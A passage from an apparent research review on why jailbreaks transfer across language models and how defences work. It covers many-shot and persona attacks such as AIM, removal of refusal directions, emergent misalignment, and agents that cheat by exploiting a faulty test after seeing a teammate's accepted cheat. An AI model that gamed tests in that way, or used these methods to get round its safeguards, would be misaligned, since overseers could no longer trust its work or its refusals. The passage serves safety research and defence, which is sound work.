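where N is the number of examples, s is less than 1, and m is the strength of steering towards the trait. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. (The table's third column uses s = 0.5 and no steering.) On Llama 3.1 8B, with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

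The good fit to the curve only modestly supports the account, because the researchers added the weakening to match earlier studies, not because Bayes' rule requires it. The steering result is more informative. Steering shifted the number of examples needed by about as much as the formula predicted, which suggests that examples and steering act on the same internal quantity. But each steering direction represented the same trait as the examples, so this doesn't show that different traits share a state.

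Other formulas fit about as well as the Bayesian one. Across seven models, Arora and colleagues found an average error of 0.163 for their Bayesian formula, 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. They do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

The factor of 1.1 is also surprisingly small. If a safe assistant would answer a harmful request one time in a hundred, and the other character always would, each example should multiply the odds by 100. Two examples would then raise odds of 1:10,000 to 1:1, yet five had no effect on Claude 2.0. The model would have to treat the examples as very weak evidence about its own character, perhaps because a user can write anything in a prompt. The account also needs an extra assumption to explain why the effect on Gemini weakened after eight examples. Perhaps a long run of bad answers makes the prompt look more like an attack.

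### Copying the pattern of answers

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve the speaker, is that the prompt contains many questions followed by direct answers and the model continues the pattern. Anil and colleagues describe two ways that induction heads, which are attention heads that find similar earlier text and copy what followed it, could produce a power law. They left testing these mechanisms to future work. The similar curves for harmless tasks fit the simpler explanation, as does the finding that translating the examples or changing the speaker labels left α about the same.

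In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenge both accounts. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Neither a particular topic nor a mixture of topics gave a consistent advantage, contrary to the original experiments.

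Harmless answers show a pattern of answering, though they are no evidence of a harmful character. Meaningless prose has no such pattern, but it also worked about as well as the harmful examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that prompt length matters most. However, their main prompts also contained a malicious instruction, and the models resisted much better when a safe one replaced it. The filler may have weakened the models' resistance to the malicious instruction without teaching them anything. If so, these experiments and those of Anil and colleagues may have measured different failures.

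Gemini's answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments must have depended on the content and apparent purpose of the advice, not just the form of the examples. Question-and-answer formatting had almost no effect when the prompt labelled the examples as mistakes to avoid, and harmless examples did not lead to misaligned answers. The model could have inferred a reckless speaker or imitated a reckless style, and these explanations make similar predictions. Testing whether reckless financial advice also leads to traits that the examples did not show, such as hostility towards the user, would help tell them apart.

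An experiment suggests another explanation, that examples can work as permission. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When GPT-4.1 agents saw one teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 86% of them cheated, up from 9%. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents the share was 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

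Vaid also tested permission and method separately. Among agents that worked alone and saw no examples, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents in teams that saw no examples and were not told this cheated in 4 of 68 cases. In another test, agents that worked alone were shown a working cheat, with no claim that anyone had accepted it, and cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Both permission and a method had an effect, and permission was enough to produce cheating without an example to copy.

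The cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, no submission carried an acceptance label. Cheating spread on the first problem in these networks, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

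## Why different models fail to the same attacks

Many-shot prompts worked on models from several developers, while examples of reckless advice made Gemini, but not GPT-5.5, misbehave on unrelated questions. An explanation of why failures recur across models has to account for both results. The search method causes some of the recurrence, because an attacker model that tends to write fiction will find fictional attacks on any target vulnerable to them. The rest must come from something the models share, such as the text they learned from, the way they represent it internally, or their safety training.

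### Similar models share more weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether attacks transfer better between models with similar representations (the activations a model computes for a prompt). They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

To compare two models, the researchers gave both of them the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token, 80% of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of the two models is

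(neighbour pairs on both models' lists) ÷ (neighbour pairs on at least one model's list).

If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure compares lists of neighbours instead of activations, so it works even when the models' activations have different lengths. The researchers used only harmless instructions to keep refusal from influencing the result.

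They then applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. An attack's strength on a model is the average of the ten scores, and the attack succeeds if the highest score reaches 0.5. A single response would have been unreliable, because for nearly one prompt in five the ten scores included both 0 and 1.

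For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. They used AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a random prompt that failed on the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on how prompts rank, a pair of models can't score highly just because nearly every prompt succeeds on both.

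No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were versions of Llama 70B.

Dissimilar models may agree because some prompts are easier for every model. A few of the 313 requests may be mild enough that most models answer them, and some of the jailbreaks use encodings that small models can't read. These prompts would raise the AUROC for any pair of models. Models in the same family were also more similar, but they may share training data and safety training as well as representations, so the correlation can't show which of these matters.

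### Making two models more alike

To separate these possibilities, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models from different families more similar and checked whether more attacks transferred. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The students learned from the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and saw none of their responses to harmful requests. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusal, each student's training data also included 5,120 refusals it had written before distillation.

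Similarity rose in all three pairs. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models shared about 59 of each instruction's 100 neighbours, up from about 44. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Attacks that were strong on the student then worked better against the teacher, whichever threshold the researchers used for "strong". This improvement was small for the smaller models and larger for the Gemma and Qwen pair.

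This supports a causal claim because distillation didn't change either model's family, size or pre-training text, so those can't explain the increase. But measured transfer can increase without the two models sharing more weaknesses. The teacher and the prompts stayed the same, so the increase must come from a change in which prompts were strong on the student. Suppose ten prompts are strong on the student and four of them work on the teacher. If three of the other six are no longer strong on the student after distillation, the transfer rate rises from 4/10 to 4/7, although no additional prompt works on either model.

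AIM, a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli, worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was distilled from Llama, it began to refuse AIM. Qwen may have acquired Llama's resistance along with its representations, which would fit the hypothesis, or the refusals in the training mixture may have made it more likely to refuse in general. Angell told the audience that the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. Distilling the same student from two teachers would help, because if the first explanation is right, attacks that work on each distilled student should transfer best to its own teacher.

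The researchers also optimized new suffixes against each student before and after distillation, and those optimized after distillation transferred better. Selection explains less of this result because the attacks were new. However, the search aimed for harmful responses that the distilled student had written with its refusal direction removed. After distillation, those responses were probably closer to what the teacher would write, so the teacher may have been easier to push towards them. The better transfer could then come from the two models' similar writing rather than their similar representations.

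### Attacks in plain language transfer best

The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. Angell uses "persona" broadly, to include requests rewritten to appeal to authority, claim an educational purpose or describe a hypothetical situation. The ciphers include simple changes to the text, such as removing its vowels. Angell also said that suffixes transferred less than the original research on them had suggested.

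The researchers argue that plain-language attacks depend on meaning, which models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. If so, the failures that models share mostly come from accepting a plausible reason for the request, and failures caused by an encoding or a string of gibberish are more specific to individual models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about optimized sequences, finding that they overfit the model they were optimized against.

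Some of the difference may come from how often each attack succeeds. An attack that works on 60% of requests to every model, for unrelated reasons, will still transfer 60% of the time, while one that works on 5% will transfer 5% of the time. Persona-style attacks were the most successful overall, so they would transfer most often even if the models had no weaknesses in common. Ciphers can also fail because the model doesn't understand the question, in which case the failed transfer is little evidence about its safety training.

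Some persona attacks don't transfer well either. AIM worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models, even though it describes its villain in detail.

### Similar behaviour with different activations

An attack can transfer between models even if their activations look completely different. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that text attacks transfer because models trained on similar data respond to text in similar ways. Attacks made directly on activations should transfer only if the models also use the same directions.

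For example, in the three-number toy model, model A's activation is (4, 1, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones. Model B is identical except that its first two numbers are swapped, so its activation for harmful requests is (1, 4, 2). A prompt that hides the harm in A also hides it in B, because the models behave identically. But subtracting (3, 0, 0), which changes A's harmful activation to its harmless one, changes B's to (−2, 4, 2) and leaves the 4 that marks the request as harmful.

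Gupta and colleagues prove a more general version. Let w be the direction that an attack on the first model exploits, and let Q be a random rotation that relates the two models' activations. The fraction of the attack's effect that carries over to the second model is

w · (Qw) ÷ ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H for activations with H dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%.

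The researchers tested the idea with soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers that go into the model in place of words. A soft prompt that jailbroke one model usually had no effect on independently developed models. Soft prompts did transfer consistently among 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model, whose activations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The researchers warn that their soft prompts varied a lot in strength from run to run, which limits what they can conclude.

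This is consistent with Angell and colleagues' findings, because their measure ignores rotation. Models A and B would have identical lists of neighbours, and so a similarity of 1, even though the directions that mark harm in them are perpendicular. But the two papers explain transfer differently. Angell and colleagues attribute it to similar representations, while Gupta and colleagues attribute the transfer of text attacks to similar behaviour. Distillation makes both more similar, so it can't show which explanation is right.

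If the same prompt jailbreaks two models, then, they may share a failure without having an activation in common.

### Causes that lie in the models

Four features of language models could make them fail to the same attacks, and each makes different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text with the same stock villains | Prompts that evoke a familiar villain work on models from many developers | Models trained without those villains fail to the same prompts |
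| Similar representations | Making two models' representations more similar increases transfer | Transfer stays the same when representations become more similar but behaviour does not |
| Safety training that mainly changes the first words of a response | Attacks that get past the opening lead to compliance | Training that also changes later words leaves the same attacks working |
| Similar safety data | Models fail where their developers' data have the same gaps | Models with very different safety data fail to the same prompts |

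### Villains in the training text

Developers pre-train their models on much of the same text, including many of the same stories about villains and evil machines. The best evidence that these characters help explain the shared failures is emergent misalignment, in which models trained on bad advice in one narrow area behave maliciously in many others. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment also in models with no safety training, so safety training can't be its source.

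*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice converged on the same direction for general misalignment. Steering along this direction controlled the bad behaviour. To train a model to misbehave only on the subject of its training data, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general solution fit the training data better and was more stable than the narrow one. It also had a greater effect on the model's predictions for pre-training text, which suggests that it uses something the model had already learned. This result fits well with Wang and colleagues' idea that malice is easy to specify.

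*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found the same convergence in the models' parameters. Fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed the parameters in similar directions, and averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models produced models that were still harmful.

The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found is limited evidence about whether attacks transfer between different developers' models. Directions can be compared only between models whose activations correspond, such as fine-tuned versions of one starting model. Their shared origin makes it less surprising that these versions change in the same way. Independently developed models might all become malicious through unrelated directions.

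In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that pre-training influences where a model fails. They used a pre-trained model's activations on particular questions, before any safety training or fine-tuning on bad advice, to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer them. But activations also encode the subject of a question, and some subjects may simply give a malicious model more opportunity to suggest harm.

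The effect may be less stable than these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but the reversal depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. General malice could still usually arise through the direction that Soligo and colleagues found, even if small details of the data determine whether it arises.

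Stock villains are a weaker explanation for why different models fail to the same prompt attacks. Most jailbreaks don't need a malicious character, and AIM, which supplies one, failed on most of the models. Some developers may have trained their models to resist AIM because it is so well known, but in that case safety training determines whether the villain appears.

### Safety training that changes the first few words

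In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. The KL term that keeps trained attackers close to their starting model can also measure this change at each position in a response, by comparing a model's predictions after safety training with those before it. Suppose safety training raises the chance that a response opens with a refusal from 10% to 95%. If refusal and compliance are the only options, the KL term is about 2.0. If training changes the probability of a later choice from 50% to 52%, the term is about 0.0008. Qi and colleagues found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens. In standard tests, making a model without safety training more likely to open with a simple refusal made it about as safe as a model with safety training.

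If developers all train their models this way, the models will share a weakness, because an attack only has to change the opening of the response. This would explain why optimizing a suffix for an agreeable opening works on so many models, but not why the same suffix would work on two of them, since each model could need a different string.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still detect harm long after the opening of a response. The researchers inserted the markers that normally begin an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses. Activations at these markers distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations at the response's own tokens, and the distinction grew clearer further into the response. The shallow part appears to be the link between detecting harm and stopping, which agrees with Chua and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal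 can return too late to stop a reply.

Some attacks fit the account poorly. With AutoDAN, a model can begin to refuse and then help anyway, so an initial refusal doesn't always determine the rest of the response. Gupta and colleagues found that some successful suffixes produced harmful answers that looked nothing like the opening the suffixes were optimized to produce. This is weaker evidence against the account, because any opening other than a refusal might be enough.

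*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its own method trains the model to assess the conversation and then write an explicit decision. The trained model differs most from an untrained one around that decision, rather than where current training has its largest effect. Shallowness therefore depends on how developers train models and is not unavoidable. If attacks transferred just as often between models trained this way, shallow training would be an unlikely cause of transfer.

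### Similar safety data

Developers may also train their models to refuse similar lists of requests, and so leave similar gaps. There is little direct evidence for this, because testing it would require comparing the developers' safety data.

An audience member at Angell's talk objected that Llama before and after refusal training would have nearly the same representations of harmless prompts, but only the trained version would refuse harmful requests. Safety data must therefore matter to some extent. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a stricter test, since a correlation is more impressive when the measure leaves out refusal. Both can be right, because similar representations may make two safety-trained models more likely to share weaknesses, while the training determines whether there is a safeguard to defeat.

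*One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses from the model they were built on. Probes on the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat predicted with about 75% accuracy or more whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version not used to train the probes. Llama 2 7B Chat had already been through safety training, so the inherited weaknesses could have come from pretraining or safety training.

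In Lynch and colleagues' tests, Claude models mislabelled another model's refusals far more often than other developers' models did. Pre-training text that all the developers use can't explain a gap that large. Anthropic's own training is a more likely cause, although the researchers had searched harder for scenarios that would affect Claude.

### Frontier models

Angell and colleagues tested only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, so their results on similarity and distillation don't cover today's frontier models. Soft prompts also require access to a model's internals. Researchers have found emergent misalignment in closed models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, but this doesn't show whether attacks transfer between different developers' models.

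It is unclear whether attacks will transfer more or less between frontier models. Angell and colleagues took their similarity measure from research on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common way of representing the world. If this convergence continues as models grow, more plain-language attacks should transfer. But safety training has improved. Fixed disguises of a request had almost stopped working on the recent Claude models that the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested, and attacks that adapt to one target's responses may not work on another.

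Developers could test this without sharing their models. Each would run its own model on the same harmless prompts and share only the lists of nearest neighbours, which are enough to calculate how similar the models are. They could then compare the similarity between models with how often attacks transfer between them.

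## Whether defenders can use the shared structure

The same prompt can jailbreak two models whose activations have nothing in common, so a defender can't expect one list of dangerous activations to work for every model. Defending a single model this way is more promising, because attacks with very different wording tend to push its activations away from refusal. A defender could reverse that push, train the model to refuse despite it, or monitor activations for it.

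Experiments with these defences are also evidence about whether attacks converge. If a defence that targets one internal change stops attacks it wasn't designed for, those attacks probably depended on that change.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, first tested whether attacks share a mechanism and then trained models to withstand it. They attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with gradient-optimized suffixes, prompts refined by an attacker model, AutoDAN's evolved templates, and a fixed set of human-written templates. The 400 harmful requests came from the HarmBench benchmark.

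For each method, the researchers averaged the change in activations over the successful attacks. All four average shifts pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would explain. The comparison left out failed attacks, so it can't show what makes an attack succeed.

They then ran the successful attacks again while restoring the refusal component of each activation:

a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂ + c r̂,

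where r̂ is the refusal direction with length 1 and c is the average refusal component for harmful requests with no attack. In the three-number toy model, c is 4. If an attack leaves the activation at (1, 5, 2), the restored activation is (4, 5, 2), and the attack's other changes remain.

When the refusal component was reset, all four attacks almost stopped working. The models' scores on general tests barely changed, so the intervention wasn't just making them refuse everything. This is a more specific test than subtracting a whole jailbreak vector, because it resets only one component. It still can't prove that the attacks worked by lowering that component, since a strong enough refusal signal might override an attack that worked in some other way.

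The result also seems to conflict with evidence that refined prompts leave a refusal signal active in late layers. But Yu and colleagues computed their direction at the last token of the user's message, where it may represent both how harmful the request appears and whether the model will refuse. Refined prompts suppress the harmfulness signal, which could explain the apparent conflict.

To make models less dependent on this direction, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests, and removed the direction about half of the time. The training minimized

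−½ log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − ½ log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request).

In the toy model, removing the direction turns the average harmful activation into the average harmless one. A model could then learn to refuse harmful requests only if they differed from harmless ones in some other way. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so the model has other differences to learn from. The researchers recomputed the direction every four training steps because activations change as the model learns. After training, the model runs with the direction left in place.

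The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three judges. "Refusal examples" means training on the same data without removing the direction. The last column gives results for a direct intervention on the activations instead of a prompt.

| Target model | Training | Suffixes | Refined prompts | AutoDAN | Human templates | Direction removed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
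| Llama 3 8B | None added | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal examples | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Direction removed | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal examples | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Direction removed | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | None added | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
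| Gemma 7B | Refusal examples | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Direction removed | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

Removing the direction helped most against suffixes, where refusal examples alone had little effect. On Mistral and Gemma, the refusal examples accounted for most or all of the improvement against human templates. None of the training prompts contained an attack, so a single internal change protected the models against several methods they had not trained on. However, more than a quarter of AutoDAN attacks on Mistral still worked.

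The method also takes little compute. Each training step used an average of 1.5 forward passes, which run the model, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. A method that generates new suffixes during training used 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes per step, about 1,000 times as many in total. Two methods that search for the most damaging change to the model's internal numbers used 11 of each.

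The training had little effect on how often the models answered harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama answered 97.6% after training (up from 97.2%), Gemma 88.7% (down from 89.2%) and Mistral 88.4% (down from 92.4%). No trained model refused more than six of 5,700 general-knowledge questions.

Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make to activations. They compared removing it with 99 random changes of the same size, and in the last few layers the removal was among the most damaging. But a random change in thousands of dimensions rarely affects anything important, so this comparison doesn't rule out a more damaging change.

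Yu and colleagues compared their own model with a Llama model trained with latent adversarial training, one of the two methods that search for damaging changes. Suffixes succeeded against the Llama model 9.1% of the time, less often than against their own, but removing the refusal direction by hand still worked 45.0% of the time. This suggests that suffixes do something different from removing the direction. A model can therefore resist most suffixes while still depending heavily on one direction.

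Some of the remaining failures occurred when a suffix led the trained Llama to answer in Italian or slang. The harmless requests used to compute the direction were very different from these, and Yu and colleagues suggest computing it from more varied language.

### How training rearranges refusal

Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist internal changes, can make its refusal easier to remove. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that the method concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more. They measured the differences in Llama 2 7B's activations between harmful and harmless requests, using 100 pairs. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences after the training, compared with 54% in the original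 model.

They then removed each model's own refusal direction. The model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original model refused 20.4%, a gap small enough to be chance. A third model, trained against changes to its input embeddings, refused 38.1%. The direction from the latent-trained model was the most effective at stopping refusal in all three models, so a defence can strengthen the shared weakness that attackers exploit.

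Researchers also disagree about whether to recompute the direction when removing it during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) computes the direction in advance, because recomputing it during training gave unstable results in its experiments. Yu and colleagues recomputed theirs throughout and still got good protection.

Both methods train a model to cope with the loss of one direction at a time. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to give the model several independent refusal directions. They present evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a single point of failure. Removing one direction made four models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and six kinds of jailbreak all reduced activity along that direction, by up to 83%. Any other directions involved in refusal weren't enough to keep these models refusing.

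Their training repeats the same steps several times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove it, along with every direction found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in that state, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Suppose the first two rounds in the toy model find the first and second numbers. Setting both to zero changes (4, 1, 2) to (0, 0, 2), so the model has to learn to refuse based on the third number alone. If an attack later suppresses the first number, the other two can still trigger refusal.

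The trained models had an average attack success rate of 1.6% across the six attacks, a relative reduction of 90.3% to 97.3% depending on the model. They answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average. Coalson and Hong also report that the attacks could not suppress all the learned directions at once.

The evaluation also measured answers to harmless prompts, which matters because a model can look robust by refusing too much. On Llama 2 7B, ordinary refusal training cut the average attack success rate from 14.2% to 2.2%, but the share of XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 72% to 30%.

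If these results hold up, some of the convergence found in earlier studies comes from how developers trained the models. Attacks on a model with several working refusal mechanisms would have no single direction to suppress.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues designed their defence around persona instead of refusal. Activation capping keeps a model from moving too far from its assistant persona. At selected layers, it changes the activation h to

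h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. Suppose v is (1, 0, 0) and τ is 3. An activation of (1, 5, 2) is two units too low, so the rule changes it to (3, 5, 2). An activation of (4, 5, 2) is already above the limit and stays the same. Ordinary steering would have shifted both.

Lu and colleagues set τ near the default assistant's average value. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. The cap reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings slightly improved some scores.

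Many attacks still worked with the cap in place. The persona jailbreaks succeeded at least 65.3% of the time without it, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of at least about 26%. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on the same tests, so the cap might do somewhat worse on new prompts.

The cap also helped in conversations where nobody was attacking the model. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusion, the capped model gave more measured answers. In the insider-trading conversation, it still played the role it was given but refused or suggested legal alternatives.

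Capping doesn't depend on which persona a jailbreak brings out, because it only limits how far the model moves from the assistant persona. This helps if jailbreaks lead to many different personas. But an attack that leaves the assistant persona intact, as suffixes seem to, would probably get past it. Lu and colleagues tested only persona jailbreaks and did not test frontier or reasoning models.

### Preparing for attacks that have not happened

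A defence trained on known attacks may fail on new ones. *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a defence trained without known attacks. Training starts with the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, then alternates between two steps. The first searches for directions that move these activations into states like those of a jailbroken model. The second trains a steering mechanism to push the simulated states back towards refusal while leaving the activations for harmless requests unchanged.

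With the defence, attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six well-known families of jailbreak. The defence's training included none of these families. As training continued, the simulated activations covered more of the subspace that real jailbreaks occupy, which may explain why the defence improved.

For this to work, the real attacks only have to lead to states within the range that the simulation produces, even if those states differ from one another. The simulation can probably cover them more easily if attacks lead to a few similar states than if they lead to many unrelated ones.

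Another option is to detect jailbreaks and block them. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, did this by looking for patterns in the activations of eight models. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-way table X, where X_ijk is the k-th number in the activation for token j of prompt i. They then approximated it as

X_ijk ≈ Σ_r a_ir · b_jr · c_kr,

with r running from 1 to 20. This reduces each prompt i to 20 numbers, a_i1 to a_i20, which a small classifier uses to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The two groups were easy to separate in every model, often from the early layers.

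The researchers used these classifiers to defend a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost its safety training. The model skipped any layer that a classifier rated more than 70% likely to be processing a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts normally. The researchers counted a jailbreak as stopped even if the output was incoherent, so the model did not necessarily refuse.

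These results don't show that the method can detect new types of attack. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection and were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. Kadali and Papalexakis say they didn't test optimized attacks such as suffixes or refined prompts.

The classifiers may not be detecting a failure state. They worked just as well on models with no safety training, which have no safeguard for a jailbreak to defeat. They must be able to recognize jailbreaks from something else, such as the prompt's style or subject. A suffix or a polite cover story might not share that style.

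A better test is to leave a whole family of attacks out of the training data. Results vary greatly. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained to predict jailbreak success did poorly on attack methods left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector called AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false alarms. All of those attacks tried to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Because every family had the same goal, the detector may have learned to recognize that goal, which would not help against jailbreaks that request many kinds of harm.

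Defenses generalize more easily to new harmful requests than to new attack methods. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports that, in most cases, its activation-based detector lost only a little accuracy on harmful goals missing from its calibration data. But the test did not vary the attack methods.

For models that also process images, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a detector without examples labelled as jailbreaks. It reports that a rival detector adapted to known jailbreaks generalized poorly to unseen attacks. This fits Kirch and colleagues' probe results and suggests that examples of known attacks can teach a detector features that new attacks don't have.

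### Learning from the first successful attack

A defender can also accept that a new attack will sometimes work and try to block similar ones quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six attack strategies, including refined prompts, many-shot prompts, ciphers and conversations that escalate gradually. Given one successful example of each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these variations and ordinary user queries to train a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the target model.

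On average across three target models, the classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies more than 240-fold. For attacks that used altered versions of the strategies, such as a different cipher, it reduced the rate more than 15-fold. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals of ordinary queries at about their original rate.

The defence needed the variations. With one example per strategy and no variations, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. A simpler defence that searched for characteristic text patterns also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its protection on altered ones.

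Peng and colleagues did not test the classifier on a new, seventh strategy. Their experiment shows that one example of an attack can be enough for defenders to block most others in the same family. This can work even if different families have nothing in common, as long as attacks within a family resemble one another.

The approach also depends on the defender noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify harmful responses after the model has sent them. Catching failures afterward may be acceptable if each one does little harm, but not if a single response could help someone cause a catastrophe.

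Newer systems such as Active Attacks and GPT-Red search for attacks before outsiders find them, then train the target model to resist those attacks. Both still depend on finding enough different weaknesses, so mode collapse, where the search keeps producing similar attacks, also limits the defence.

### A theorem about input defences

Some researchers argue that a whole class of defences can't work. Munshi and colleagues, who made the basin maps, claim that no continuous input defence can remove a basin without harming ordinary use. They rely on a theorem from Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues' *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which concerns defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. The theorem assumes the following:

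- The space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't split into separate pieces.
- Each prompt x has a harm score f(x), which changes continuously. Some prompts score below a threshold τ and are safe, and others score above it.
- The defence D is continuous, so it rewrites very similar prompts in very similar ways.
- D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

D must therefore leave unchanged at least one prompt z whose score is exactly τ, so no such defence can bring every prompt below the threshold.

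The proof is short. In a connected space that contains both safe and unsafe prompts, some prompt z at the threshold must have safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. D leaves those safe prompts unchanged, and because D is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the only remaining question is what it implies for real defences.

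For a one-dimensional example, let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. D leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. For prompts above 0.5, let D(x) = 1 − x, which rewrites 0.9 as 0.1 and 0.6 as 0.4.

This defence meets every assumption, yet it puts every prompt except 0.5 below the threshold. The whole region above 0.5, the basin in this example, has become safe. The basic theorem guarantees only that a borderline prompt will remain, which may be harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is acceptable.

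Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger result that does leave some prompts unsafe, but it needs another condition. A prompt x stays above the threshold if

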